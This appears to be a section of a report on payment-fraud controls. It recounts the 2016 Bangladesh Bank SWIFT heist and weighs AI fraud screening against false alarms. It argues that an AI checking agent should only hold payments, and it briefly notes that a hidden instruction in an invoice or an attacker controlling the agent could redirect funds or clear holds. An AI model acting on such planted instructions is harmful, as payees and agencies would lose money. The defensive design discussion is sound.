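In February 2016, thieves tried to take $951 million from the account Bangladesh's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They broke into the central bank's computers and used stolen credentials to send payment orders through SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international transfers. An AI agent with the same access could send the same orders.

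Reuters reporters Das and Spicer reconstructed what happened. The first of 35 orders reached the New York Fed just before 10 a.m. on Thursday, February 4, which was late evening in Dhaka, where the weekend was about to begin. The Fed rejected all 35 because they did not name the intermediary banks. The thieves corrected the format and resent them, and five orders worth $101 million went through automatically.

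Bangladesh Bank should have noticed the fraudulent payments quickly. Its SWIFT software normally saved or printed a copy of each message and recorded it in a database, according to a criminal complaint from the U.S. Department of Justice. But the thieves had disabled the printer with malware. The official on duty on Friday found no printouts, assumed an ordinary fault, and left it for others to fix. Because the printer was down, nobody saw New York's queries about the payments either.

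Staff got the messages to print at about 12:30 p.m. on Saturday, roughly 40 hours after the first order. They then emailed, called and faxed New York, but the contact details they had found were for weekdays only. The New York Fed's staff probably saw the bank's warning at 7:30 on Monday morning, nearly 94 hours after the first order. The loss formula should therefore include the time until someone stops the payments, not just until someone notices them.

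A manual review stopped most of the money. The New York Fed did not pay 30 of the orders, worth about $850 million, or 89 percent of the total. Das and Spicer report that staff looked more closely because the orders contained the word "Jupiter", which was part of a Philippine bank branch's address and also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions. The tanker and the company had nothing to do with the theft, and a source called the outcome a "total fluke". Four of the orders that had already gone through contained the same word, so the match helped only with orders that had not yet been paid.

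A spelling mistake saved another $20 million. The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* reports that the intermediary, Deutsche Bank, and a bank in Sri Lanka queried the order because it misspelled "foundation" as "fundation" in the name of the Sri Lankan recipient. The remaining $81 million went to four accounts in the Philippines under false names.

Fortune (2016) reported that the New York Fed reviewed payments mainly for money laundering and sanctions violations, and considered its clients and SWIFT responsible for preventing unauthorised transfers. In the eight months to January 2016, Bangladesh Bank sent 285 payment instructions, none for a payment to an individual. A simple program that held the first payment to any individual would have stopped all four Philippine transfers without any AI.

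After the theft, the New York Fed had to telephone one of a few Bangladeshi officials, whose voice samples it held, before acting on an order. By August it wanted to end these calls because they delayed genuine payments, according to Fortune (2016). A compromise would be to call only about unusual orders. More generally, when agents make payments, the bank should send confirmations directly to a system that the paying agent cannot change, and a missing confirmation should raise an alarm.

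Recovery has been slow. The Philippines returned $15 million, and about $66.4 million was still missing in August 2026, according to The Daily Observer. A court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from the Philippine bank that had held the accounts, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025), but the order did not return the money to Bangladesh's account. The US agency with the duplicate schedules needed only 38 days to recover its money. Thieves spend or hide what they steal, so an agency should not count on recovering it when setting limits for payments to new accounts.

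### AI as the checker

The U.S. Treasury began using machine learning against check fraud at the start of fiscal year 2023 and recovered $375 million with it that year, according to its *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M*. Miskell put the amount prevented and recovered over the next two years at more than $1.9 billion.

These figures are good evidence that the screening is useful, but they do not measure its accuracy, because they leave out how many genuine checks the software flagged and how much fraud it missed. They also do not show how much the Treasury would have recovered with simpler methods. The Treasury's *Do Not Pay* page gives a larger figure of $11.7 billion for fiscal year 2025. That figure covers "potential" fraud and improper payments that the Treasury helped agencies prevent, detect or recover, and the page does not attribute it to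 AI.

Simple rules can also find many improper payments. The Small Business Administration used a rules-based tool, without AI, to identify $4.7 billion in pandemic loans that went to ineligible recipients or unauthorised uses (Thomas, 2026, *Fraud and Improper Payments*). An agency should therefore run such rules first and use AI for what they cannot do, such as comparing an inspection report with an invoice.

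Medicare uses about 250 models a day to search claims for signs of fraud. A Medicare official said at an industry event, according to FedScoop, that she uses the results to decide where to take a second look and when to tell her team to stop payments.

### What false alarms cost

The U.S. Treasury announced that by July 2026 it had screened over 885 million payments in its new verification process and returned more than 4,900, worth about $99 million, because the payees appeared to be dead. PYMNTS's *Identity Verification Gets a Pulse Check* points out that the department did not claim all of them were fraudulent. The Treasury also did not report how many of the payees turned out to be alive.

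Even a low rate of false alarms would be a problem at this scale. If an AI checker wrongly held one payment in a thousand, it would wrongly hold 885,000 payments, or about 180 for each payment the Treasury returned. Officials reviewing the held payments would find almost nothing wrong and would soon start releasing them without reading them.

Holding a payment harms some payees much more than others. A roofing company that borrows $40,000 for ten days at 8 percent interest to cover a held payment pays about $88. A pensioner whose payment stops may miss the rent, and correcting the record can take time. U.S. Treasury (2026) explains that Do Not Pay does not own the data from one outside source of death records and cannot update it. An agency that confirms a pensioner is alive should therefore store that finding, or the same error may stop the next payment.

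Agencies can reduce this harm by telling the payee at once, giving benefit payments priority, and setting a deadline for someone to decide. If the deadline passes without a decision, it seems reasonable to release a regular pension to its usual account but keep holding a first payment to a new account. Thomas notes that errors also erode trust in the government's ability to detect fraud.

### Why the checker should only hold payments

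A checking agent needs permission to read and hold payments, but not to create, change or release them. If it wrongly holds the roofer's $40,000, an official can release the money the next day. If it could change the account number, a mistake or a hidden instruction in an invoice might send the money to a thief. The payment would also no longer be the one the certifying officer certified.

Permission to release payments is similarly dangerous, because an attacker who controlled the agent could clear every hold, including those from other checks. When the agent finds a wrong account number, it should hold the payment and explain the problem to an official. The agency then prepares a corrected payment, which goes through approval and certification again. The Treasury's death screening works in much the same way, returning suspicious payments to the agencies for review.

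A faulty checker could stop every pension on payday, so its holds also need a limit. If it tries to hold more than 1 percent of a pension run, for example, the system could alert an official, who would decide within the hour whether to delay the rest. Agencies also need clear authority to hold payments. At a January 2026 hearing, *Curbing Federal Fraud* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2026), the subcommittee's chairman called the Treasury the last barrier before payment but said it was "not always allowed" to pause a payment.

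### Who should audit the checker

According to Malik, the Treasury's AI Governance Board oversees high-impact AI in coordination with officials such as the chief risk officer, while individual bureaus manage lower-risk uses. The board also coordinates AI investment and manages a central fund for AI projects, so it has an interest in their success. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Compliance Plan* describes a regularly audited inventory of AI uses, but an accurate inventory does not show whether a fraud-checking system makes good decisions.

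The department's inspector general is a better choice, with GAO comparing results across agencies. Neither runs the payment systems or benefits from the fraud prevention credited to the checker. The team that runs the checker may be tempted to count every held payment as a success, including those later released. Auditors should take their data from the payment system and the banks, not from the checker's own reports.

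Auditors need to examine held payments to measure false alarms, and payments the checker let through to measure misses. Misses are harder to measure because they are rare. If one in 10,000 of the payments let through is bad, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. Auditors should therefore also give the checker test payments with known errors, like those suggested earlier for certifying officers, and have the executor block any that the checker misses.
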